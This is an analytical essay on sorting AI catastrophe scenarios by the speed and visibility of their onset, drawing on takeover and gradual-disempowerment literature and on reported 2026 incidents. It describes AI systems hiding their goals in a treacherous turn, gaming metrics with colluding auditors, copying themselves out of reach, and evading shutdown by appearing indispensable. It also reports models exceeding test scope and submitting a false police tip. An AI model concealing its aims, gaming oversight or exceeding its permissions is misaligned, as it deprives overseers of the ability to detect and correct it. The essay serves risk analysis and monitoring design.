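# Speed and visibility in classifying how an AI catastrophe begins

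## Sudden and gradual stories of AI catastrophe

Researchers who write about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort their scenarios into two groups. In a sudden scenario, an AI system seizes power or kills people in one decisive move. In a gradual scenario, people lose influence bit by bit until they can no longer regain it. In practice, writers often sort scenarios by what people notice, even though the two groups appear to be defined by time.

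In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI deceives its developers and builds a successor that is loyal to it. People have their last real chance to stay in control in December 2027. The AI attacks in mid-2030, more than two years after the loss of control, according to a passage quoted in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Even then it works quietly, with biological weapons that spread through major cities before anyone notices. Yet Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the scenario among accounts in which AI systems "rapidly seize control".

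A change that takes months can count as gradual, just as a plot that runs for years can count as sudden. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about software organisations that make business deals on their own. Within 150 days of the first release, they have arrangements with almost every major company. People get cheap goods and free houses, and for the first year almost nothing looks like an attack. Critch classes the story as "fast", but it is also close to the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which people lose influence over society without a coordinated grab for power. That description sets no minimum number of years.

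### Misalignment, catastrophe and loss of control

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. This can happen because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing the systems' goals by hand, and they cannot fully predict what a system will learn.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes two ways for training to go wrong. One is goal misspecification, where the target that developers set only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place.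 When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

The worry about more capable AI systems rests on an argument called instrumental convergence, which holds that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with almost any objective (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Such a system could harm people without being hostile to them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagines a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is told to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question.

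Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" after grading 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The main weakness was that the experiments took place in artificial settings, so their results may not carry over to real use. The studies also covered systems only up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The hope about monitoring depends on the danger being visible, so it could hold for a fast-moving danger and fail for a slow one.

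People could also lose their influence without any AI seeking power. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI will tend to beat one that refuses to, and governments and armies face similar pressures. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, questions whether this is a separate danger. It grants that AI could disempower people without explicitly seeking power, but argues that these paths still depend on misaligned AI.

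"Catastrophe" here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. This is narrower than everyday usage and close to what Bostrom calls an existential risk, which would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently limit its potential. People also use "loss of control" for much smaller events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails technically counts. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, searched the literature for a shared definition and found none they could use. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

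Only the "impossible" cases count as catastrophes here, and they need not involve mass death. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, all lasting indefinitely. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent such an outcome, and it can pass without anyone knowing. The onset is the period from the first step towards the catastrophe to the point of no return.

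### Takeover and erosion

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the idea of machines taking control in the early decades of computing. The best-known modern version is the treacherous turn, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning. The story is unsettling because good behaviour during testing wouldn't show that an AI shares our goals, since an AI that was waiting to strike would behave well too. Most writing on AI takeover since then, including *AI 2027*, has some version of this structure.

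The other family of stories does not require a sudden strike. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which opens by doubting the standard picture of a surprise takeover. In the first half of the essay, AI gets very good at whatever people can measure. Police forces reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, but over time they do so by hiding failures. Investors own more on paper but have less and less say in decisions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished "accumulative" risk, where smaller harms build up past a critical threshold, from "decisive" risk, where one abrupt event does the damage. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues gave this family its most popular name, gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people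 to work, pay taxes and staff the police, and that AI could end that dependence.

Jedlička objects that people would notice and push back. He argues that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition, when history suggests that people interpret new technologies, argue about them, organise and sometimes change their course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that economic growth could hide the shift for a while, and that even people who see it may fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to shape policy and public opinion.

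One answer is about whether people can tell what is happening, and the other is about whether they can do anything once they know. Jedlička's objection is strong against a slow change that everybody can see. It is much weaker against a change that looks like good news, such as free houses, because people rarely organise against something they welcome. How many years the change takes does not determine whether the objection holds.

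### What the labels mean

The history of the labels "bang" and "whimper" shows how speed and visibility came to be confused. In 2002 Bostrom used them for two of his four categories of existential risk. A bang was extinction in a "relatively sudden disaster". A whimper was a civilisation that loses what we value "gradually but irrevocably". Both definitions specify pace, but neither mentions whether anyone notices. Bangs could include an engineered virus with a long latency, which could spread widely before people knew about it.

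Christiano used the same two words in 2019, but by then they described visibility as well as speed. The "bang" in that essay is a rapid cascade of failing automated systems that probably brings "lots of obvious destruction". The "whimper" is slow, and there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano also notes an exception to this pairing of speed with visibility, in which generals could issue an order one day and find that the automated army ignores it, with no overt catastrophe before or after.

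Other labels have the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with "abrupt" action by misaligned systems, but add that the action may follow a period of deception, which could be long. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety engineering paper, lists "an overt and quick takeover" as an option under the speed of loss of control, although "overt" describes visibility, not speed. *Q&A* (2026), on loss of control, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes the most dangerous scenario as one where control slips away so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late, so slowness is supposed to explain why people fail to notice.

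People confuse speed with visibility because fast events often catch people out, and slow changes are often hard to spot when each month looks much like the last. These are only tendencies. A building can burn down in an hour in front of the whole street, or fill with an odourless gas in minutes without anyone noticing. Termites can eat its beams for ten years without the owner knowing, while a crack in the front wall can widen for years in plain view.

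### Four combinations

If speed and visibility can vary separately, there are four kinds of scenario instead of two. Speed means how much calendar time the onset takes. Visibility means how easily an observer, for now the general public, can tell what is happening while it happens. The literature already includes scenarios of all four kinds.

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Critch's "flash war": an automated warning system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone. | Critch's "flash economy": automated organisations come to dominate trade within months while most people enjoy the benefits. |
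| **Slow** | Critch's slow war: both sides keep building deadlier robots, and casualties mount until no one is left. | Christiano's "whimper": institutions meet their official targets while people lose any real influence over them. |

The usual labels, "sudden" and "gradual", fit the flash war and the whimper quite well, which may be why they have lasted. The flash economy and the slow war are harder to place. People probably don't expect a "gradual" change to be over in about a year or a "war" to last for decades.

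The grid is rough, partly because visibility depends on who is looking. In the flash economy, well-connected executives and some government agencies notice the change early, while most individuals do not. The treacherous turn is hard to classify because it has a covert phase, in which the AI hides its aims, and an overt phase, in which it acts on them. The covert phase can be slow and hidden while the overt phase is fast and obvious to everyone, so a single label for the whole story will be wrong about one of them.

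People may also see a danger and be unable to stop it. In one of Critch's slower stories, people ask their governments to shut down a network of automated companies. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Slowness can still help when people can see what is happening. Critch notes that a slow war leaves more chances for somebody to make peace than a fast one.

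### Why the sorting matters

People use these categories to decide what to fund. According to Kulveit and colleagues, most work on existential risk from AI has responded either to deliberate misuse or to abrupt action by misaligned systems. That work includes methods for keeping AI honest and tests for dangerous abilities. They think gradual disempowerment needs different tools, such as statistics on AI's share of the economy or on how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes paths to gradual disempowerment without power-seeking as much less worrying than power-seeking AI. A funder who agrees will mostly keep funding tests for dangerous abilities.

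The sorting also affects what researchers study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both passively ceding control and AI actively undermining it as loss of control. But Uuk and colleagues left the passive route out of their review, and Bengio and colleagues cover it mostly in a separate part of their report. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess. A company that follows the code has far more evidence to draw on for the active route than for the passive one.

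IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels of severity for policymakers to track, on the view that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually and that early detection allows timely intervention. At level 3, people can still reverse the problem. At level 4, they may not be able to, and the AI may be concealing what it does. This plan is sensible if the early levels are visible. If an AI starts concealing its behaviour at level 1, the extra years of a gradual onset help only if someone has a test that can detect the concealment.

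The word "sudden" can mislead in the other direction, because it suggests that there will be nothing to find before the attack. A good test might find something during a covert phase that lasts two years, although in *AI 2027* it would have to do so before the end of 2027 to be of much use. Christiano adds that if people do well at fixing small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that is alarming enough to justify expensive precautions. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases, incidents after an AI system's release may not be detectable at all, so they regard monitoring as necessary but not sufficient.

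## What speed measures

Whether a catastrophe is fast depends on which part of it is timed. Two readers of *AI 2027* could agree on every date in the story and still disagree about its speed. The attack is quick, but it comes about two and a half years after people's last real chance to stay in control, and the deception behind it starts even earlier.

Forecasters have the same problem when they discuss AI "takeoff". Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, measures it from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult to when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's mental work to when it could automate all of it. Davidson's best guess was three years to go from 20% to 100%, and less than a year to go from human-level AI to superintelligence.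 The same forecast can therefore sound slow or fast, depending on which number someone quotes.

### Four markers on a timeline

Most of these disagreements go away once people specify four moments: the first step, the point of no return, the first visible harm, and completion.

The first step is the earliest event that weakens people's control over their future and that they don't reverse. This definition needs some limit, or one could trace every AI catastrophe back to the invention of the computer. In a story about a scheming AI, the first step might be the first time the AI hides a goal from its developers. In a story about drift, it might be the first major decision that a ministry hands to AI and never takes back.

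The point of no return has the same meaning as before. The first open harm is the first serious damage that the public can see. Completion is when everyone is dead or people have no control left.

The onset runs from the first marker to the second, the point of no return. The lag runs from the point of no return to the first open harm, and the endgame runs from the first open harm to completion. "Speed" on its own refers to the speed of the onset, because people can no longer prevent the catastrophe after the onset ends.

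The markers don't always come in this order. In Critch's slow war, the first open harm comes before the point of no return, so the lag is negative and the damage itself serves as a warning. Christiano's "whimper" may have no open harm, in which case the lag is undefined.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Bostrom's account of an AI takeover is the usual model of a sudden catastrophe. It has four phases, but he describes the pace of only two.

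| Phase | What happens | Length in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a "seed AI", which can improve itself. Programmers do most of the work at first. | Unspecified |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and each improvement helps with the next. | Short: a "rapid cascade" |
| Covert preparation | The AI plans, hides its abilities, pretends to be docile and gathers money, computers and human helpers. | Unspecified |
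| Overt implementation | The AI no longer needs secrecy. It kills everyone in a strike, or destroys their habitat with huge construction projects. | Short: a sudden strike, or perhaps days or weeks of construction |

Bostrom points out that someone can expect machines to take a long time to reach human level and still expect them to go from there to superintelligence very quickly. He calls this second stage the takeoff, and classifies it as fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable and an explosive one likely.

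Covert preparation could be short or long. In an example Bostrom takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then tricks or pays someone to mix the vials that arrive, and the mixture forms a crude microscopic machine that can build better ones. Some laboratories advertised a 72-hour turnaround, so this part might take only days or weeks. But the scenario would work just as well if the AI waited ten years. The strike itself may also need slow preparation. In one version, the AI first lets tiny self-copying devices spread around the world at concentrations too low to detect.

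The point of no return is also unclear. Bostrom warns in his preface that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, it would stop people from replacing it, and "our fate would be sealed". That puts the point of no return at the end of self-improvement, before covert preparation begins, so catching the AI during covert preparation would be too late. Yet the AI in the scenario hides its progress to avoid setting off alarms, and it may still be on an isolated computer. If the alarms could still work, the AI hasn't won yet, and catching it during covert preparation might save everyone.

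### Why the economy is a poor clock

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world economic growth visibly accelerates. Many people expect faster growth to signal the arrival of powerful AI.

More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. But the two may depend on different abilities, and each would come after its own delay once AI has the abilities it depends on. Anyone who expects them to arrive together needs to explain why the abilities and the delays should match.

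Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come second. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace many workers, but a single copy might be enough to steer a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, which could take years. Politics and war can move faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. At first, a misaligned AI might only have to persuade powerful people that a faulty safety method worked and that its critics are paranoid.

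The weakest part of the case is a historical comparison. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. A commenter replied that growth in Britain was already unusually fast by 1700, and Kokotajlo conceded that the example gave less support than it had seemed to. The argument about separate delays doesn't depend on this example. That argument is also modest, since Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could instead come at the same time as faster growth, or years later.

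Open harm can arrive late for similar reasons. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo imagines a superhuman AI that is still confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The conquest might take years, but people have already lost. Dating this catastrophe by its first open harm would place it too late, because the onset would then include years in which people could no longer change the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the error would be about two and a half years.

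Kokotajlo defines the point of no return slightly differently, as the day when people who work on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. A government might still be able to act after that day, so Kokotajlo's date can fall earlier than the point defined above, when nobody can prevent the outcome.

In another of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak AI systems make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. The online discussion *ai timelines and points of no return* covers a similar "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch the systems off but no longer have the political will. One objection there is that political will comes and goes. If it could return in time, people haven't yet passed the point of no return in the strict sense.

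### Timing a change without events

Kokotajlo notes that influence might also be lost over several years rather than in one day. There may then be no event to date, and it is easier to measure how long a share of influence takes to change.

Let *x* be the share of consequential decisions outside effective human control. A decision is consequential if it affects many people or is hard to undo, as with setting interest rates, buying weapons or closing hospitals. People have effective control over a decision if they understand it well enough to judge it and could change it. For example, a minister who lets an AI draft the budget and then rewrites half of it has effective control. Managers lack effective control if they approve everything an AI proposes because refusing would bankrupt the company.

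The speed of the change is then the time *T* that *x* takes to rise from 10% to 90%:

*T* = (date when *x* reaches 90%) − (date when *x* reaches 10%)

Leaving out the first and last 10% keeps a few early experiments or a few holdouts from dominating the result. Davidson made a similar choice in picking 20% as the start of takeoff. A 5% threshold seemed too low because one success, such as driverless vehicles, could reach it. 50% seemed too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. Davidson calls the choice "fairly arbitrary", and 10% and 90% are arbitrary too.

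Here is an example. Suppose *x* follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. At 10%, there is one decision outside human control for every nine inside it. At 90%, there are nine outside for every one inside. The ratio of outside to inside therefore has to grow 81-fold, which takes about 6.34 doublings. If the ratio doubles every three months, then:

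*T* = 6.34 × 3 months ≈ 19 months

If *x* is 10% in January 2030, it reaches about 31% in July 2030, 64% in January 2031 and 90% in August 2031. The same curve takes about 40 months to rise from 1% to 99%, so people who compare two scenarios need to use the same thresholds for both.

Many people would call the change in this example gradual because no single month contains a dramatic jump, but "gradual" can mean either smooth or slow. *davidson on takeoff speeds*, a commentary on Davidson's work, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one next to it.

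The speed at which AI capabilities grow is also a separate quantity, because people may take years to hand over decisions that an AI could already make.

The biggest difficulty with *x* is deciding what to count. A decision to launch nuclear weapons matters more than a thousand planning permits, and people would disagree about how much more. The statistics that Kulveit and colleagues want on AI's share of corporate decisions would help, but an AI can make a decision that people still control. No value of *x* marks the point of no return, either. People might be able to recover from 60%, but not from 20% if that 20% includes command of the army. *T* substitutes for the length of the onset when nobody can find the events that would mark its start and end.

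### A ten-year plot and a one-year handover

Two imaginary cases test these definitions.

In one scenario, an AI starts plotting against people in January 2030. It hides its aims and cooperates for ten years, then seizes power in a single day in January 2040. People could have switched it off at any time until that morning.

In the other case, a society hands its decisions to AI over one year because AI makes them better and more cheaply. The share of decisions outside effective human control rises from 5% in January to 95% in December, along the same kind of S-shaped curve. Prices fall and nobody gets hurt. By the end of the year, people can't take back control of the decisions.

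| | Ten-year plot | One-year handover |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Ten years | At most one year |
| Lag | None | No open harm to count to |
| Endgame | One day | No open harm to count from |
| Rise from 10% to 90% | Less than a day | About nine months |

Measured by onset, the plot is at least ten times slower than the handover, though most people would call the plot sudden and the handover gradual. They would be right about the seizure, since "sudden" often means too quick for people to react. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to a driver with perfect brakes who still crashes because the car covers too much ground before the driver responds.

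The plot is slow even if the AI spends nine of those years just waiting, because a developer who tested the AI in 2034 could still have stopped it, provided the test could find something. Soldiers who learned of the plot on the day of the seizure would have had only hours. A single speed for the whole story would therefore mislead either the developer, who needs to know the length of the onset, or the soldiers, who need to know the length of the endgame.

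Small changes to the plot also affect the numbers a lot. Suppose that in 2036 the AI hides a backup that nobody could ever switch off, and this guarantees its victory. The seizure still takes one day in 2040, and the public sees the same thing. But the onset lasts six years instead of ten, and the last four years are lag. The rise in *x* still takes less than a day if the AI leaves every important decision to people until the seizure. If it secretly steers their decisions beforehand, *x* starts rising earlier.

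Someone who dates catastrophes by their first open harm could not date the handover, because it has none. One year would be very quick for a handover. The essay *My AI Opinions* considers the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Control over the most important decisions could pass to AI faster or slower than office work does. But even an eight-year handover would have a shorter onset than the ten-year plot.

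## What visibility measures

The ten-year plot gives a developer ten years to catch the AI, but those years help little if no test can find what the AI is hiding. Visibility concerns what an observer can tell at the time, so a plot still counts as invisible if investigators reconstruct it from old records only after the AI has won.

A complete claim that a danger is "hidden" specifies who is looking, what they are looking at, which method they use and how often that method is wrong. For example, someone could check the claim that a developer who reads every tenth record of a model's work will miss about 90% of one-off lies.

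### Who sees what, and how well

An AI company can examine its models and read their transcripts, which are records of what the models wrote and did. An outside auditor sees whatever the company agrees to share. Regulators often rely on what companies report to them, and the public mostly sees products, prices and the news.

One observer can also help another see more, as when a company preparing for an outside audit learns something about its own model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, when it found a set that its own earlier search had missed. These included a January incident in which an early version of a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during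 a security test.

An observer might look at an AI's goals, its actions or the effects of those actions. In Critch's flash economy, everybody can see effects such as free houses, but nobody can tell from them how much influence people have lost. Goals are usually harder to observe than actions or effects because people mostly have to infer them, although auditors try to find hidden goals more directly.

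An instrument can miss a real case or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Both rates matter, because an instrument would have no misses if it flagged every case and no false alarms if it flagged none.

Anthropic's first scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After the January incident turned up, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. That was far more than people could read, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The scan found the four known incidents again, or about one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and nothing else as severe.

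The number of incidents the wider scan missed is harder to estimate. The scan found all four known incidents, but a scan that misses 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The four may also have been easier to find than most, since Anthropic had already found them.

An observer can also miss things by not looking often enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If every run carries the same independent risk, a tester who reads every transcript perfectly still has a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong after one run and a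 31% chance after five.

### From detectable to acted on

"Nobody noticed" can describe several different failures. Suppose an AI copies itself to a server outside its developer's control. People have to get through five stages to deal with the copy and can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | The network keeps a log of the transfer. | There is no log, so no search could find the copy. |
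| Detected | An engineer or an automated monitor picks out the transfer. | Nobody reads the log. |
| Recognised | Someone understands that the AI has copied itself. | The engineer takes the transfer for a routine backup. |
| Publicly known | People know about the copy, and know that others know. | The company keeps quiet, or people who suspect something think they are alone. |
| Acted on | Someone deletes the copy or shuts the AI down. | Officials argue until the AI has made more copies. |

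People might later say "nobody noticed" about almost any of these failures, but the failures need different remedies. Keeping more logs helps if the evidence was never recorded, but if engineers misread the logs they had, they need to get better at interpreting them.

The stages don't always come in this order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the response comes before anyone has recognised the problem. A company can also fix a fault without telling the public, but it can't deal with every danger alone, and public knowledge matters much more when many people have to act together.

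Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people can privately recognise a danger and still do nothing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If the students in a group had each decided independently, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

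The students in groups could see the smoke as well as the students who were alone. Yudkowsky thinks the fear of looking foolish kept them from reacting. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody loses face by leaving. The alarm creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Grace (2021) summarizes Yudkowsky's claim about AI as a prediction that no future development will create common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable.

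How strangers react in a smoky room is weak evidence of how governments with years to think will act. People also disagree about how often society needs an alarm before it acts. Those who think it usually needs one can point to Covid-19 and global warming, where the response was slow even after many experts had recognised the danger.

The embarrassment of expressing alarm about AI in public seems to have faded since 2017, at least for prominent people. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the main American technology companies met President Trump and signed an agreement to police themselves, amid dire warnings from AI leaders. Action is further behind, as Trump described the agreement only as "morally binding".

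### Why a conflict might not look like one

According to a related argument, a conflict between humanity and AI would never look like one to the people living through it. In films about robot uprisings, everyone can see the enemy and knows that everyone else can too. The argument rests on two main reasons to expect a real conflict to be less obvious.

Most signs of danger have innocent explanations. An AI that buys data centres might be preparing to take over, or it might just have a lot of customers. Officials who are 90% sure of a plot may hesitate to order a shutdown, because a mistake would cost a lot of money and might end their careers. A capable AI could make them more hesitant by giving a public-spirited reason for every step, and by staying useful to so many people that switching it off would clearly hurt someone.

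The other reason is that "humanity" doesn't act as a single body. There is no world government, and many people would not be following events closely enough to notice that anything was wrong. An AI could win over a political party, an industry or a dictator, and the conflict would then look like an ordinary dispute with people on both sides. The AI could deal with its opponents one at a time, answering each lawsuit with better lawyers, each boycott with cheaper products and each bill with more lobbying. Once these responses reliably worked, people would, without a battle, have passed the point of no return.

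In this story some people recognise the danger, and they may be warning everyone they can reach. They fail because they can't turn what they know into common knowledge. Better tests would help only if the results were convincing enough that people felt safe acting on them.

"Never" is probably too strong. Secrecy takes time and effort, so an AI that could win openly would have little reason to hide. The argument mostly applies to an AI that is strong enough to manage its reputation but too weak to win a fight, and nobody knows whether that stage would last weeks or decades. Another objection is that people would have their own AI systems, some of which could expose the plot. This helps less if the most capable systems are copies or close relatives of the same model, because they might share the same fault. Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's transcripts already raises a mild version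 of this problem.

### Four causes of low visibility

The most familiar cause of low visibility is an AI that deliberately conceals what it does. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that in AISI's tests, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Anthropic's case studies include simulations in which a model altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Keeping more records offers little protection against an AI that can edit them. A concealed danger can also get harder to see as AI improves, even if the instruments stay the same.

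Sometimes people can see the signs but can't interpret them. A developer has every number inside a model but can't simply read the model's goals from those numbers. Actions can also be ambiguous. An AI that shares people's goals and one that doesn't might both start by acquiring money and computing power, which help with almost any plan, so an observer could record every step accurately and still not know which AI took them. Interpreting these signs requires better science, because more surveillance would mostly add records that nobody understands.

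People can also fail to collect or heed signs that they would easily understand. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four break-ins the company investigated. The January incident still went unnoticed until August because the first search left out the relevant transcripts. Finding it required only a more complete search, not a breakthrough. This kind of failure takes fairly little effort to fix, but it can easily happen again when a company produces hundreds of millions of transcripts.

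The last cause is that the measurements themselves can become misleading. Developers train AI systems on human feedback and other measures of success, which could include economic output, unemployment or approval ratings. Some writers on AI takeover call these measures a "sensory window" because they provide the view of the world that training depends on. The people overseeing the AI often rely on the same measures. Training rewards the AI for making the measures look good, which it can do with or without improving the world.

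Suppose an AI that runs a factory colludes with the AI auditors who value its output, and together they report an excellent quarter with no real revenue behind it. The owners discover the trick and add a check to prevent it, and then the reports look excellent again. The owners can't tell from the reports whether the factory is now making money or the AI has found a trick that the check doesn't cover. As AI systems become more capable, they may find it easier to control what reaches the sensors than to produce the results that the owners want.

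With a wider window, meaning more and better measurements, an AI would have to be more capable to take control while keeping the measurements looking good, so people should have longer to respond. But a wider window may also mean fewer warnings, because training discourages only the failures that show up in the measurements. When the measurements are crude, training leaves many small accidents uncorrected, and people outside the system may notice them, as when neighbours smell a factory's fumes. Better measurements allow training to remove most of these accidents, leaving the faults that nobody measures.

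An AI can game a measure without intending to keep a secret. The police forces in Christiano's essay reduce complaints partly by hiding failures, and a system could learn to do this just because it earned a good score. More inspectors reading the same complaint figures wouldn't find the problem. They would need a separate source of information, such as interviews with people who had stopped bothering to complain.

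### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News, the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

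Claude submitted the false tip in an instant, and both Anthropic and the police had a record of it. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned about it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in their own records. Anthropic therefore knew about the tip before the police did.

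| Stage | Anthropic | Philadelphia police | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | July 18, in its test logs | July 18, in the tip records, but with little to show that an AI wrote it | Not before the announcement, without access to either record |
| Detected | September 28, after 72 days | October 7, after 81 days | October 9, after 83 days |
| Recognised | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
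| Acted on | September 28, when it ended the test process | October 8, when officers met Anthropic and traced the tip | No collective response to this tip |

The public learned of the tip on October 9, when the police issued a statement and Anthropic published a report. Anthropic had acted on the problem 11 days earlier. Recognition dates are approximate, because an organisation can take days to work out what it has found. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review.

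Anthropic and the police failed for different reasons. Anthropic had a full record of what its model did, but nobody found the relevant part for ten weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it considered less risky until last. That order is sensible if staff have limited time, but it meant that problems in the tests considered less risky stayed hidden longer.

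The police had a worse tool, a spam filter, which looks for unwanted messages and has no special ability to recognise an invented witness. It kept the false tip from detectives, but also from anyone who might have questioned it. If the filter had let the tip through, a detective would have seen a short, plausible message with the name and contact fields left blank. Many real tips probably look like that. The police might have detected the tip within a day and still not recognised that an AI had written it.

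Even after everyone knew what had happened, Anthropic and the police assessed it differently. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that the cases it found, including some on other government websites, had minimal real-world impact. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". These judgements can both be right, since a harmless message can expose a serious weakness in monitoring.

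The model's motive is less clear. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours in the report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because no restriction kept Claude from using the form. Novaknown reported that Anthropic also suggested Claude was only producing example content for its task. This seems more plausible, but it is an inference from a transcript, and the police, who had only the tip, could not check it. Even for Anthropic, the goal behind the action remained partly a matter of interpretation after the action itself had become visible to everyone.

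The delay could have mattered more if the mistakes had been worse. Novaknown, citing other news outlets, reported that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. They submitted 19 of these in August, while the Philadelphia tip was still unread. The department processed none. If someone had found the tip in July, Anthropic might have tightened its form-submission rules before August.

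Anthropic's real-time classifier would probably not have stopped the tip. It looks for models that break out of a test or get internet access unexpectedly, and this test gave Claude access to real websites on purpose.

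## The treacherous turn: a sudden act after hidden preparation

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip in Philadelphia, even though Claude did nothing to hide it. In a treacherous turn, the AI would hide its goals, perhaps for years, before acting openly for a few days or even seconds.

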